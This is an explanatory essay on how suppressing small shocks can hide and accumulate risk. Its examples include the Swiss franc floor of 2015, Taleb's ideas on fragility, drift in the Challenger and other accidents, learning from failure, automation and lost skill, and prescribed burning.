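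The Swiss central bank bought 188 billion francs' worth of foreign currencies in 2012, nearly a third of Switzerland's GDP, according to Dukascopy's *Swiss central bank spends $199 billion in 2012 on foreign currencies*. In 2014 it bought only 25.8 billion francs' worth, according to FXStreet (2016). By the end of 2014 its reserves had reached 495 billion francs, so a 10% fall in their value would have cost it about 50 billion.

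The euro then weakened sharply in early January 2015. Jordan (2015), in *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate*, told shareholders that the bank could have kept the floor only through permanent purchases "of rapidly increasing magnitude". The SNB bought 86.1 billion francs' worth of foreign currency in 2015, most of it in January.

On 15 January 2015 the Swiss National Bank abandoned the floor. The euro fell to a record low of 0.8517 francs within minutes, according to FX Markets' *Swiss franc uncapped, one year on* (2016). That day's official European rate was 1.028, 14.4% below the previous day's. Automated trading may have contributed to the initial plunge. Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2018) found in *Judgement Day* that trading algorithms withdrew from the franc market after the announcement, while human traders did the opposite.

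Currency brokers lost heavily because they had let customers bet with very little of their own money. A customer might put up €2 to bet €100 on the euro against the franc. If the euro then fell 14.4% at once, the customer would lose €14.40, and the broker would have to recover the €12.40 beyond the stake from a customer who might not have it. If the euro had instead fallen by about 1.1% a day for two weeks, the broker could have closed the position after two days, with almost no loss beyond the customer's stake.

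The American broker FXCM was left with $225 million of bad debts and needed emergency funding, according to Business Insider. The London broker Alpari UK became insolvent. Households in central and southern Europe that had borrowed in francs suddenly owed more in their own currencies. Hungarians mostly escaped this because their government had converted such loans into forints the year before, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) notes.

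These losses don't prove that the floor was a mistake. Jordan (2015) argued in *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates* that it had protected the economy from serious harm and given businesses time to adjust. Judging that claim would require knowing what a much stronger franc would have done in 2011. A gradual exit would also have been difficult, because investors would have bought francs as soon as the SNB announced that it would lower the floor the following month. The bank has since intervened without promising a particular rate, and bought 5.2 billion francs' worth of foreign currency in 2025.

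### Why past prices hid the risk

*What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models* (Danielsson, 2015) applies six standard risk models to the euro's exchange rate against the Swiss franc. The models estimate value at risk, here the loss that a holder should exceed on only one day in 100. The accompanying page on Models and Risk (2015) lists the estimates for a €1,000 holding, which lost about €144 when the floor ended.

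| How the model uses past prices | Estimate for 15 January | Estimate for 19 January |
|---|---|---|
| Gives recent days the most weight | €1.59 | €89.36 |
| Weights the last 1,000 days equally | €11.42 | €16.19 |
| Takes roughly the tenth-worst of 1,000 days | €14.04 | €14.90 |

The first model updates its estimate of variance each day by adding 94% of the old estimate to 6% of the latest squared price change. If the price doesn't move, the variance shrinks by 6% a day and the estimated loss by about 3%, so the estimated loss halves roughly every 22 trading days. By 15 January the model's estimate of a typical daily move was about 0.07%, and the actual move was more than 200 times that.

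The other two models did better only because the 1,000 days of data they used included the turbulent months before the floor. When Danielsson used 500 days instead, all from the floor period, the estimate in the last row fell from €14.04 to €6.82.

Several estimates were also too high afterwards. As Danielsson points out, the jump came from a gap between the supported price and the market price, and that gap had now closed. (It may have closed too far at first, since the euro was back at about 1.09 francs by March 2016.)

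Traders didn't see the jump coming either, although they had more information than past prices. Mirkov, Pozdeev and Söderlind (2015), in *Did Markets Anticipate the Removal of the Swiss Franc Cap?*, used option prices to estimate the range in which traders expected the exchange rate to be three months later. Before the announcement, the range was narrow and stable, with no tilt towards a stronger franc. It had narrowed by another 0.004 to 0.0055 francs on days when the SNB's chairman promised to defend the floor with "utmost determination". Earlier research that Mirkov and colleagues cite found that traders never fully trusted the floor, although their confidence in it grew from late 2012.

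The promises therefore suppressed the warning signs along with the price. In the week before the floor ended, according to ANZ Bluenotes (2015), the SNB's vice-chairman Jean-Pierre Danthine said that it "must remain a pillar of our monetary policy". *SNB’s Danthine* reports that he later said it had been "absolutely certain" that the floor would end. Both statements could be sincere, because a temporary policy can be certain to end without a known end date, but only the date would have helped a trader.

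### Fragility as a response to shock size

The brokers' losses grew much faster than the size of the price move. In *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, Taleb and Douady (2012) define fragility in a way that captures this. Let *s* be the average shortfall of an outcome below its normal level, and let *ξ* be the part of *s* that comes from results below a chosen threshold for severity. Fragility is ∂*ξ*/∂*s*, or how much *ξ* grows when the outcome becomes slightly more variable on the downside. They show that a system becomes fragile to a source of stress when harm rises more than proportionally with the size of the shock.

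Suppose harm is the square of the shock. A system that always receives shocks of 5 suffers harm of 25 each time. If the shocks are equally likely to be 1 or 9, their average is still 5, but the average harm is 41. If harm were proportional to the shock, the average harm would be the same in both cases.

Taleb and Douady argue that anything that has survived for long must respond to shocks in this disproportionate way. They say financial markets have at least 10,000 moves of 0.1% for every move of 10%. If harm were proportional to size, the small moves would do 100 times as much damage as the large one. The argument is less convincing for systems that repair themselves between shocks, since they can survive many small shocks even if harm is proportional.

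This work's definition of fragility favours suppression on its own, because a fragile system does better when shocks vary less, though people often cite the work against suppression. The argument against suppression also requires that suppression turn many small shocks into a few large ones, as avoiding cascades does in the sandpile model. The franc plausibly fits, because the floor held back price changes that then happened all at once. The franc example doesn't settle whether politics works the same way.

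### The argument about political order

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, and the political economist Mark Blyth published *The Black Swan of Cairo* (2011) shortly after the uprisings in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. They argued that the rulers and their foreign backers had suppressed ordinary political volatility, which let risks build up unseen, and that the longer a crisis is delayed, the more damage it does. The blog Mind and Market (2011) quotes their conclusion that there is "no stability without volatility" and notes their point that variation is information, so foreign intelligence agencies can learn little from a country where dissent is never visible.

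Taleb and Treverton (2015), in *The Calm Before the Storm*, compared Syria with Lebanon. Syria had looked stable for decades and then fell into civil war. Lebanon had been through a long civil war of its own and frequent crises, yet it withstood the arrival of huge numbers of Syrian refugees. They proposed five signs of a fragile state:

- centralised decision-making
- an economy that depends on few sources of income
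- heavy debt
- little political change
- no recent record of surviving a large shock

The first and fourth come closest to suppression. A country can have an undiversified economy or a large debt without anyone suppressing political change.

### Does political calm lead to collapse?

Repression can prevent small protests, and there is good theoretical support for the claim that it also hides information. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran explained why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. In his account, people under repression hide their views, and each will protest only once enough others do.

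Suppose a country has ten citizens, and one of them protests whatever happens. The other nine each join once the share of citizens protesting reaches a certain level, which is 20% for two of them and 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100% for the rest. The lone protester is only 10% of the population, so nobody follows. If one of the two people with a 20% threshold becomes slightly angrier and will now join at 10%, that person joins, which brings in the next, and soon nine of the ten are protesting. Just before the change, an observer would have seen only one protester and couldn't have told from that how close the country was to revolution.

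This shows why a revolution can come without warning, but it doesn't show that repression makes people angrier each year. Some opponents emigrate or give up, and a government can buy off others, so grievances may not build up as reliably as fuel in a dry forest.

Taleb and Treverton also chose their main comparison after Syria had collapsed. Taleb deserves some credit for writing in *The Black Swan* (2007) that calm dictatorships such as Syria and Saudi Arabia faced a larger risk of chaos than Italy. But two countries are a very small test, and only Syria collapsed. Taleb and Treverton called Saudi Arabia an "easy call" and argued that a $30 fall in the oil price would do it much more than twice as much harm as a $15 fall. Oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, and the Saudi monarchy survived. Authers (2017), in *Saudi Arabia crackdown and persistence of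 the unforeseen*, reported that Taleb still considered Saudi Arabia the most fragile nation on earth.

Taleb and Treverton's judgment that Venezuela was fragile held up much better, as its economy soon collapsed. Lebanon is the most awkward case. Its banks and currency collapsed from 2019, after the central bank had held the pound at about 1,500 to the dollar since 1997. The peg suppressed volatility in the exchange rate, but Taleb and Treverton had been looking at Lebanon's politics. Lebanon's heavy debt was also one of their warning signs. Yet they judged that Italy showed no signs of fragility, although its public debt was above 130% of GDP. If the signs can be set aside when a country seems robust for other reasons, it is hard to say which outcome would count against the signs.

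Evidence from many countries supports some of the signs. In *State Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2025) applied Taleb's definition to 448 recessions between 1970 and 2024. Leaving out those caused by conflict or the break-up of a state, they classed 54 as disproportionately steep. The main weakness was dependence on a single activity, such as oil or tourism, in 43% of these, and debt, mismanagement or similar imbalances in 39%.

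The results for political shocks are less favourable. Cebotari and colleagues found that coups were more likely in countries that were politically unstable or had recently had a coup. This conflicts with the idea that turmoil protects a country from later shocks, though Taleb and Treverton could reply that they meant countries that had recovered from a shock. Coups were also more likely where democracy was weak, which fits Taleb and Treverton's view of autocracies. The model predicted coups fairly well, as nine of the ten countries that had one in 2020–22 were among the 25 with the highest predicted risk. But its predictions relied on conditions such as poverty, inequality and weak government, and the researchers did not test whether a calm past itself raised the risk.

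Research on civil war and state failure gives the strongest evidence against a simple link between repression and collapse. *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?* (2001), by Håvard Hegre and three co-authors, found that civil wars were more common in countries between autocracy and democracy than in harsh autocracies or full democracies. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Jack Goldstone and colleagues, similarly found that partial democracies with bitterly divided factions were at by far the greatest risk of instability. State discrimination against minorities also raised the risk, so some forms of repression do seem to destabilise states.

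These studies mostly measure how often states break down. They don't show whether a breakdown is more destructive after long repression, which is closer to what Taleb and Blyth claimed. Syria's war had killed more than 100,000 people by the end of 2013, but Czechoslovakia's communist government fell in 1989 almost without violence after four decades in power.

Long-lived repressive states such as North Korea are, on their own, weak evidence against the theory. If repression tripled the yearly risk of collapse from 1% to 3%, about half of repressive states would still be standing after 23 years, compared with 79% of the others. A defender of the theory can therefore accept that many survive, but has to say what collapse rate it predicts. Otherwise, they could explain away any survivor as a state that hasn't collapsed yet.

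Calm democracies pose a different problem for the theory. Taleb and Treverton admire Switzerland, but largely the same four parties have shared its federal government since 1959. They could reply that Swiss voters often overrule the government in referendums and that the cantons make many of their own decisions. That seems right, and it suggests that how often governments change is a poor measure of political volatility. Calm is more likely to be real where people are free to protest, publish and vote a government out, but rarely do.

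### Signs of suppression before the break

A steady price or a quiet street looks the same whether the calm is natural or enforced, so the best evidence of suppression is the effort that goes into maintaining it. A central bank propping up its currency has to spend reserves. If it has 30 billion left and spends 2 billion a month, it can last 15 months at that rate, and probably less once other people do the same calculation and start selling the currency.

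The SNB's growing reserves showed that the franc was under pressure. Swissinfo reported that they rose from 462.7 to 495.1 billion francs in December 2014, when the bank also resumed buying foreign currency and announced a negative interest rate on deposits. But the reserves were a poor guide to when the floor would end. The bank had bought far more foreign currency in 2012, and anyone who bet against the floor then would have waited more than two years. Denmark came under similar pressure just after the Swiss floor ended. Its central bank bought foreign currency, cut its deposit rate to −0.75% and kept the krone's peg to the euro.

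A gap between official and free prices is more direct evidence, because it gives a rough estimate of *F* − *P*. By the end of 2019, a dollar cost about 2,000 Lebanese pounds on the street, a third more than the official rate, and by 2023 it cost around 90,000. But the gap opened only months before the banks began restricting withdrawals, so savers had little warning. Interest rates can give an earlier warning. Mexico fixed its peso from 1954 to 1976, and for years before the devaluation, peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, apparently because savers wanted compensation for the risk of devaluation.

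Politics has no market price to compare with an official one, so observers have to rely more on watching the government's controls, such as new censorship, mass arrests or limits on leaving the country. Tighter controls suggest that a government is facing more pressure, but its collapse may still be far off. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop its people from leaving, and its government lasted another 28 years.

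## Drift towards accidents and the loss of small failures to learn from

Safety researchers use "drift" to describe how the margin between normal work and an accident, in a refinery or on a railway, can shrink for years without anyone deciding to shrink it. A central bank that props up its currency, by contrast, knows it is doing so because it has to keep buying. Safety researchers also worry that an organisation with few small failures has little to learn from. The two problems overlap, but people can drift despite plenty of warnings, as NASA's engineers did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

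### Work near an unseen boundary

The standard picture of drift comes from *Risk management in a dynamic society*, by the safety researcher Rasmussen (1997). The paper treats the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. Crossing the first puts the firm out of business, crossing the second makes the work more than people can bear, and crossing the third leads to an accident. People usually can't see where the third edge is.

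Conditions vary from day to day, so workers keep trying slightly different ways of doing the job. They tend to keep the ones that save effort, and managers encourage the ones that save money. Both pressures push the work towards the limit of safe operation, which people can't feel in the way they feel too much work or too much expense.

Backup defences make that edge harder to see. Suppose 1,000 events a year test a plant's three independent defences, and each defence fails one time in 100. All three will fail together, causing an accident, about once in 1,000 years. If workers stop using one of them, the plant can expect an accident about every 10 years. The workers save time, and because about 90% of years will still pass without an accident, nothing seems to have changed.

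Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of 193 lives after leaving port with its bow doors open. People in charge of cargo, passengers, schedules and crews had each saved time or money in their own area, and none could see how the savings combined. Rasmussen concluded that if the crew had avoided that mistake, something else would very likely have set off the accident later. His conclusion is plausible for a ship with so little safety margin left, but nobody can check it.

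The picture also gives a reason to doubt simple safety improvements. If engineers widen the safety margin, people may adapt by working closer to the limit of safe operation, and a redesign that also makes the loss of control more sudden can leave them worse off. Safety campaigns counter this drift only while they continue. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the limit is and let them practise near it.

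### The Challenger seals, flight by flight

Rasmussen explained why people move towards the boundary, and the American sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how they can notice this and still think they are safe.

The shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and two rubber rings sealed each joint between them, a main seal and a backup. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced what happened instead:

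| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | a main seal lost 0.053 inches of its thickness of about 0.28 | NASA left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | main seals burned on two joints | the contractor calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and that a seal would hold with 0.095 gone |
| January 1985, seals at 53°F | hot gas got past main seals, and heat reached a backup for the first time | the contractor called this "not desirable but … acceptable" |
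| April 1985 | a main seal never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and its backup lost 0.032 | NASA put a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |
| January 1986, seals at 31°F | a joint failed, and all seven crew members died | – |

The erosion in April 1985 was almost twice the calculated maximum, which assumed that the main seal would form a seal. NASA had decided in 1982 that it could not count on the backup seal, but a review in February 1985 still cited the backup as a reason for accepting damage.

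A safety check caused some of the damage. To test a joint, technicians pumped air between the rings, which could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings. The holes then focused hot gas on the main seal. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers knew about this side effect but accepted it because at lower pressures the putty could hide a seal that didn't work.

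In *System Effects*, Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from the design as normal. The warnings were hard to interpret as they arrived. Some were mixed, because the flights of October and November 1984 came back with undamaged seals. The damage of January 1985 was easy to dismiss because that week's cold was so unusual. Damage then became routine, with burns or heat marks on eight of the next nine flights. Senior managers relied on the project's own engineers for information, so each review mostly confirmed the last.

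The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, was harsher. In an appendix to its report, he compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's reply that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'". She argued that the engineers had analysed the damage and sincerely believed that it was safe to fly.

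Later events favour Vaughan. After Challenger, the managers responsible moved to other posts or retired early, which should have helped if the problem was reckless individuals. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after years of accepting damage from falling foam. But sincere belief doesn't make the analysis good. The commission's records show heat damage to the joints between booster sections on all four flights with seals colder than 65°F, and on only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature made no difference, a split that lopsided would come up about once in 250 times. (Choosing the cut-off afterwards makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was.)

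The Challenger accident is a poor example of an organisation having too few small failures to learn from. The backup seals kept the earlier failures from doing harm, but engineers could still measure the burns on the O-rings.

### How success can use up the margin

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, added a reason why a long run of success can itself be dangerous. Engineers build in a safety margin, and managers who see no failures conclude that some of it is unnecessary. They trim it, the next attempt also succeeds, and they trim again. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning and argue that it continues until something serious breaks.

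Suppose a company performs a risky operation 20 times a year. At first it fails once in 1,000 times, but after each year without a failure, managers cut costs in a way that doubles the risk. There is a 54% chance that the first five years pass without a failure. If they do, the managers will have seen 100 successes in a row by the end of the fifth year, even though the operation is now 16 times as dangerous as it was in the first. Most of those successes came when the operation was safer, so they don't show how risky it is now.

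Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) extends the argument to the bodies that are supposed to prevent drift. One of its main cases is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a screw that controlled the tail wore out, killing all 88 people on board. In 1985 the airline greased the screw about every 700 flight hours. It lengthened the interval in several steps, to about 2,550 hours by 1996, and regulators accepted the changes. Each step was modest, and the people approving it mostly compared the new interval with the previous one instead of the original.

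Rasmussen describes the pressures behind drift, Vaughan the change in what people regard as normal, Starbuck and Milliken the role of success, and Dekker the complicity of outside overseers. In all four accounts, drift can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule.

### Whether anyone can see drift in advance

All these accounts start from an accident and work backwards, which is a serious weakness. Every organisation changes its procedures in small steps, most of which save money. People call the result drift if an accident follows and efficiency if nothing goes wrong. Marcus and Nichols (1999) observe in *On the Edge* that victims' lawyers always find warnings that the company failed to act on. The lawyers would probably find similar warnings at many companies that never had an accident.

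Defenders can point out that some people gave warnings before the outcome was known. In January 1978 a NASA branch chief wrote that proper sealing was "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the contractor, warned that a flight might fail if the company didn't find a solution in time. These two warnings are evidence against the charge that nobody could have known, but they don't show that such warnings are usually right, because many shuttle parts were unexpectedly damaged on every mission and most of that damage never destroyed anything.

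A better reply is to measure the margin directly. Researchers can record burn depth, hours between greasings and the number of defences out of service before an accident, and could then test whether organisations with shrinking margins have more accidents later. They would have to choose the organisations without knowing which had failed. Until someone does this widely, drift is a weak basis for predicting the next accident, though it describes well how certain past accidents developed.

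Drift is not inevitable. NASA grounded the shuttle to repair other faults, including a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, when the danger was clear to engineers. Engineers seem to have drifted mainly where the damage was ambiguous and the shuttle appeared to tolerate it.

### What a clean record can show

Even without drift, a lack of failures makes it hard to know how safe a system is. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). A treatment that has harmed none of 1,000 patients could still harm one in 333.

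Challenger's last flight followed 24 shuttle missions without a loss, so by this rule the true risk could have been as high as about 12% a flight. Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the risk at around 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The flight record could not settle the disagreement, because even at 1 in 100 there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

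Noticing a change in risk is harder still. Suppose the risk doubles at two operators, one with 50 incidents a year and the other with one every two years. The table shows how long each would need to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the change, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| | 50 incidents a year | One incident every two years |
|---|---|---|
| The old rate is known exactly | 10 weeks | 20 years |
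| The old rate has to be estimated from past records | 4 months of records before the change and 4 after | 36 years before and 36 after |

The second operator is 100 times safer, so it takes 100 times longer to notice that it is getting worse. By the time it had enough data, it would probably have replaced its equipment and most of its staff. It is still much better off, because with its risk doubled it has one incident a year, compared with 100 at the other operator.

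### Very safe systems

The French safety researcher René Amalberti argued in *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001) that the methods that make a dangerous system safe stop working once it is very safe. The remaining accidents come from unusual combinations of events, each harmless by itself, so reports of individual errors no longer predict them well. He thought that trying to eliminate every remaining error could do harm, partly because people learn from errors.

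Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, tested these ideas on Norway's railways, which had only two major accidents in the 50 years to 2011. Those two accounted for 46 of the 81 deaths in train collisions, derailments and similar crashes. Estimates of the current risk therefore depend on how researchers treat them, and Elvik and Voll's estimates for 2011 range from 0.33 to 1.01 expected deaths a year in such crashes.

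Because the railways have so few accidents to count, they count incidents such as faulty signals and trains that overrun a stop. Staff reported 2,722 of these in 2002 and 15,995 in 2011. Hazards may have increased, staff may have noticed more of them, or staff may only have become more willing to report them. Accidents did not rise with the reports, which is evidence against the first explanation, but Elvik and Voll could not choose between the other two.

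Many of the incidents could never have become accidents. Trains passed red signals nearly 700 times a year, often because the signal was faulty and the track ahead was empty. Where the danger was real, a collision would still have required the automatic brakes and several other defences to fail. Some drivers had begun to rely on the brakes. One told researchers that "you use ATC [automatic train control] now and then for automatic stopping".

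A routine can also disappear when nothing seems to depend on it. In March 2010 an operator at the Alnabru freight yard in Oslo released a set of empty container wagons by mistake. They rolled down to the harbour and killed three people. The rules required a parking brake on any train left for more than four hours, but staff did not know about the rule and had never applied it, and the yard had gone almost 40 years without a serious accident.

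All this supports Amalberti's claim that safety makes information scarce and ambiguous. It gives much less support to the idea that safety undermines itself. The accident rate on Norway's railways fell by more than 80% between 1962 and 2011, and commercial aviation has a similar record, so people can evidently reduce the remaining risk even when they have poor information about it.

### Do organisations learn from failure?

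The case for valuing small failures assumes that people learn from them. The most-cited support is Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010), which examined more than 4,600 orbital launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. In their model, which used the number of earlier successes and failures by the same organisation, an organisation's earlier failures reduced its chance of a failed launch more than its earlier successes did.

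According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations also retained the lessons of failure for longer. After one year, they kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, they would keep about 70% of the lessons from failure after three years and 4% of those from success. But they learned little from small failures and near misses, which are the events that suppression removes. Even taken at face value, then, the study better supports learning from disasters than tolerating minor trouble.

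Evidence of learning from failure can be misleading, because the usual statistical method finds learning even in random data. Bennett and Snyder (2017) showed this in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* by simulating 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure whatever had happened before. The method estimated that each past failure cut the chance of another by 3 percentage points, which is more than the entire 1% risk.

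The error comes from counting successes and failures separately. If you split the record after each failure, every piece except perhaps the last is a run of successes that ends in a failure. Within each piece, the failure always comes when the count of successes is highest, so success seems to make failure more likely. Past failures then get the opposite effect in the model, which keeps its predictions near the true rate. The result looks like complacency after success and learning after failure. A second statistical problem makes such results seem significant in about half of random data sets, instead of the intended 5%.

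Bennett and Snyder then studied liver transplants with a sounder method, which looks at how one outcome affects the next few. They found no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failures, and in some versions of the analysis one failure made another more likely. In 2026 their paper won a prize from the journal *Strategy Science*, and the prize committee said the flaw had shaped "an entire literature's conclusions" about learning. They did not reanalyse the rocket launches, and rocket engineers may well learn more than surgeons, since they can spend months investigating each loss. But the figures of 89% and 34% deserve little weight.

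Companies can also forget what they learned from a failure. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, found that a serious error made drug companies concentrate on safety for a while. As the error receded into the past, their attention moved back to other goals such as innovation, and the risk of another serious error grew. If that is right, a company's safety may depend partly on how recently it had a serious error. Minor failures would remind people of the danger only if people found them alarming, and the Challenger engineers found theirs less alarming each time.

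### Near misses as proof of safety

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people react to near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an imaginary space mission who had skipped a check. Depending on the version, the mission succeeded, failed, or survived a fault only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one and well above the one who failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

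In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Everyone got the same estimate of the danger. Those who also heard that rovers had come through similar weather unharmed still knew the odds but worried less about them, and were more willing to drive.

NASA did something similar in 2002, when it barely investigated after the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam at launch and came home safely. The next year, the same kind of foam loss destroyed Columbia, and the investigation filled thousands of pages.

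A near miss shows both that the system nearly failed and that it held. The lesson people draw seems to depend on whether they can see how close the system came to failing. An organisation that eliminates its near misses loses some warnings but also some false reassurance, and nobody has shown that the warnings are usually worth more.

### Texas City and the accident triangle

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. It poured out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Managers had treated the refinery's injury rate, which was low for the industry, as a sign of good safety. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2007 that relying on this rate had led them to misjudge the danger from the refining process itself.

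Better warnings were available than the small failures the refinery's managers were counting. The same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, and operators had run the tower too full on most earlier start-ups. The refinery did not investigate those events properly.

Their mistake has a long history. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), the insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing the less serious accidents at the base would also reduce the major injuries at the top.

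That follows only if the events at the base and the top share causes. Suppose a refinery has 300 slips and cuts and 10 leaks of flammable gas a year. A campaign for better boots and gloves halves the slips and cuts. Total incidents fall by 48%, but the risk of an explosion doesn't change. It may even rise if the managers take the improvement as a reason to spend less on maintenance.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who worked on one of the Texas City reports, describes workplace safety and the safety of engineered systems as "almost totally different fields" in *Safety III* (2020). The triangle is more accurate where injuries and disasters start from the same hazard, as in mines, where a falling rock or a moving vehicle can either bruise or kill a worker. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore examined more than 25,000 American mining sites in a 2018 paper in *Risk Analysis* and found that sites with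 more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later.

Heinrich's own wording was narrower than the popular version, since the 330 accidents were supposed to be of the same kind. The triangle is useful when read that way. A railway can learn about collisions from trains that pass a red signal into an occupied section, but not from cracked windows or dead light bulbs. Likewise, preventing small failures removes information about a growing danger only if those failures would have revealed it. A refinery could prevent every cut finger without losing any knowledge about its towers.

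### Skill that nobody uses

People lose practice as well as information when a machine handles the small problems. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using industrial plants as the main example. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator spends most of the day watching and has to take over when something unusual happens. The job is hardest then, and it calls for skills the operator has had little chance to keep up.

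Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of automated plants had learned their skills by running plants by hand. Their successors would not have that experience, so a plant could work well for years while relying on skills that new operators were not learning. Simulators help, but trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of.

Automatic control can also conceal a fault. Suppose a valve is slowly clogging and a controller opens it a little further each day to keep the flow steady. This works until the valve is fully open, and then the flow drops. The operator, who has seen no trend in the flow, takes over a plant with no margin left. A display of the valve's position would have shown the problem weeks earlier, so the danger comes less from the control itself than from operators not seeing how much it is compensating.

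Pilots provide the best evidence on skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Stephen Casner and colleagues, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument-reading were rusty but mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

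Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found a clearer loss of hand-flying skill in *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach to landing. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, generally flew the approach less precisely than short-haul pilots. The two results are compatible because a pilot can fly less precisely and still land safely.

The crew's thinking seems to have failed on Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The crew never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the two pilots at the controls had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. But at least a dozen other crews had met similar sensor failures and kept control, so automation had not left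 pilots in general unable to cope. Airlines later had to add that failure to their simulator training, which is a far safer way to give pilots practice than letting the autopilot fail more often.

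## Allowing small failures on purpose

An airline can prepare its pilots for a failed sensor by simulating one, but a forester can't get rid of fuel by simulating a fire. People who argue for allowing small failures often lump together four practices that act on different mechanisms:

| Practice | Examples | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerating failures that happen anyway | letting a remote lightning fire burn, accepting a set number of website errors | reduces the stock, if the failure uses any up, and keeps information coming |
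| Causing small real failures | prescribed burning, switching off a server during office hours | reduces the stock, or reveals weak points and gives people practice |
| Simulating large failures | bank stress tests, flight simulators | supplies information and skill, but leaves the stock alone |
| Loosening a control | releasing a flood from a dam, giving a river back part of its floodplain | brings back natural variety |

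Allowing or simulating small failures achieves little if it doesn't address the way risk builds up. For example, a bank with too much debt still has too much after a simulated crash, unless someone makes it raise capital.

### How a prescribed burn works

A prescribed burn starts with a written plan for a piece of land with clear edges, such as roads, streams or strips of bare soil. The plan sets the range of wind, humidity and fuel moisture in which crews may burn, and how many people and engines must be ready in case the fire escapes. Suitable days can be scarce because the fire won't spread if the fuel is too damp, and the crew may lose control if it is too dry.

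On the day of the burn, the crew lights a small test fire. If it behaves as expected, they usually start along the downwind edge, where the flames creep against the wind and leave a burned strip. They then light more strips further upwind, and each fire runs only a short way before it reaches burned ground. Afterwards they patrol the edges and put out smouldering logs.

Davis, Peeler and colleagues (2024), in *Tamm review*, combined 40 studies of wildfires that later reached treated forest in the western United States. In dry pine and mixed conifer forests, they compared the severity of those wildfires inside and outside the treated areas:

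| Earlier treatment | Average change in wildfire severity |
|---|---|
| Thinning (cutting smaller trees), then a prescribed burn | −72% |
| Thinning, then burning the cut branches in piles | −62% |
| Prescribed burn alone | −62% |
| Thinning alone, with the branches left on the ground | −27%, but possibly chance |
| An earlier wildfire | −25%, but possibly chance |

Thinning alone removes the ladder fuels but leaves more fuel on the ground. In 40% of the measurements, wildfire was more severe in forest that had only been thinned than in untreated forest. Burning seems to work because it removes the accumulated fuel.

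The benefit did not clearly depend on temperature, wind or humidity, which is some evidence against the view that treatment is useless in bad fire weather. But foresters don't choose sites at random, and places where they could burn safely without thinning may already have held less fuel. Davis and colleagues also looked only at severity inside treated areas, so their results provide little evidence about whether burning reduces the area of the largest fires.

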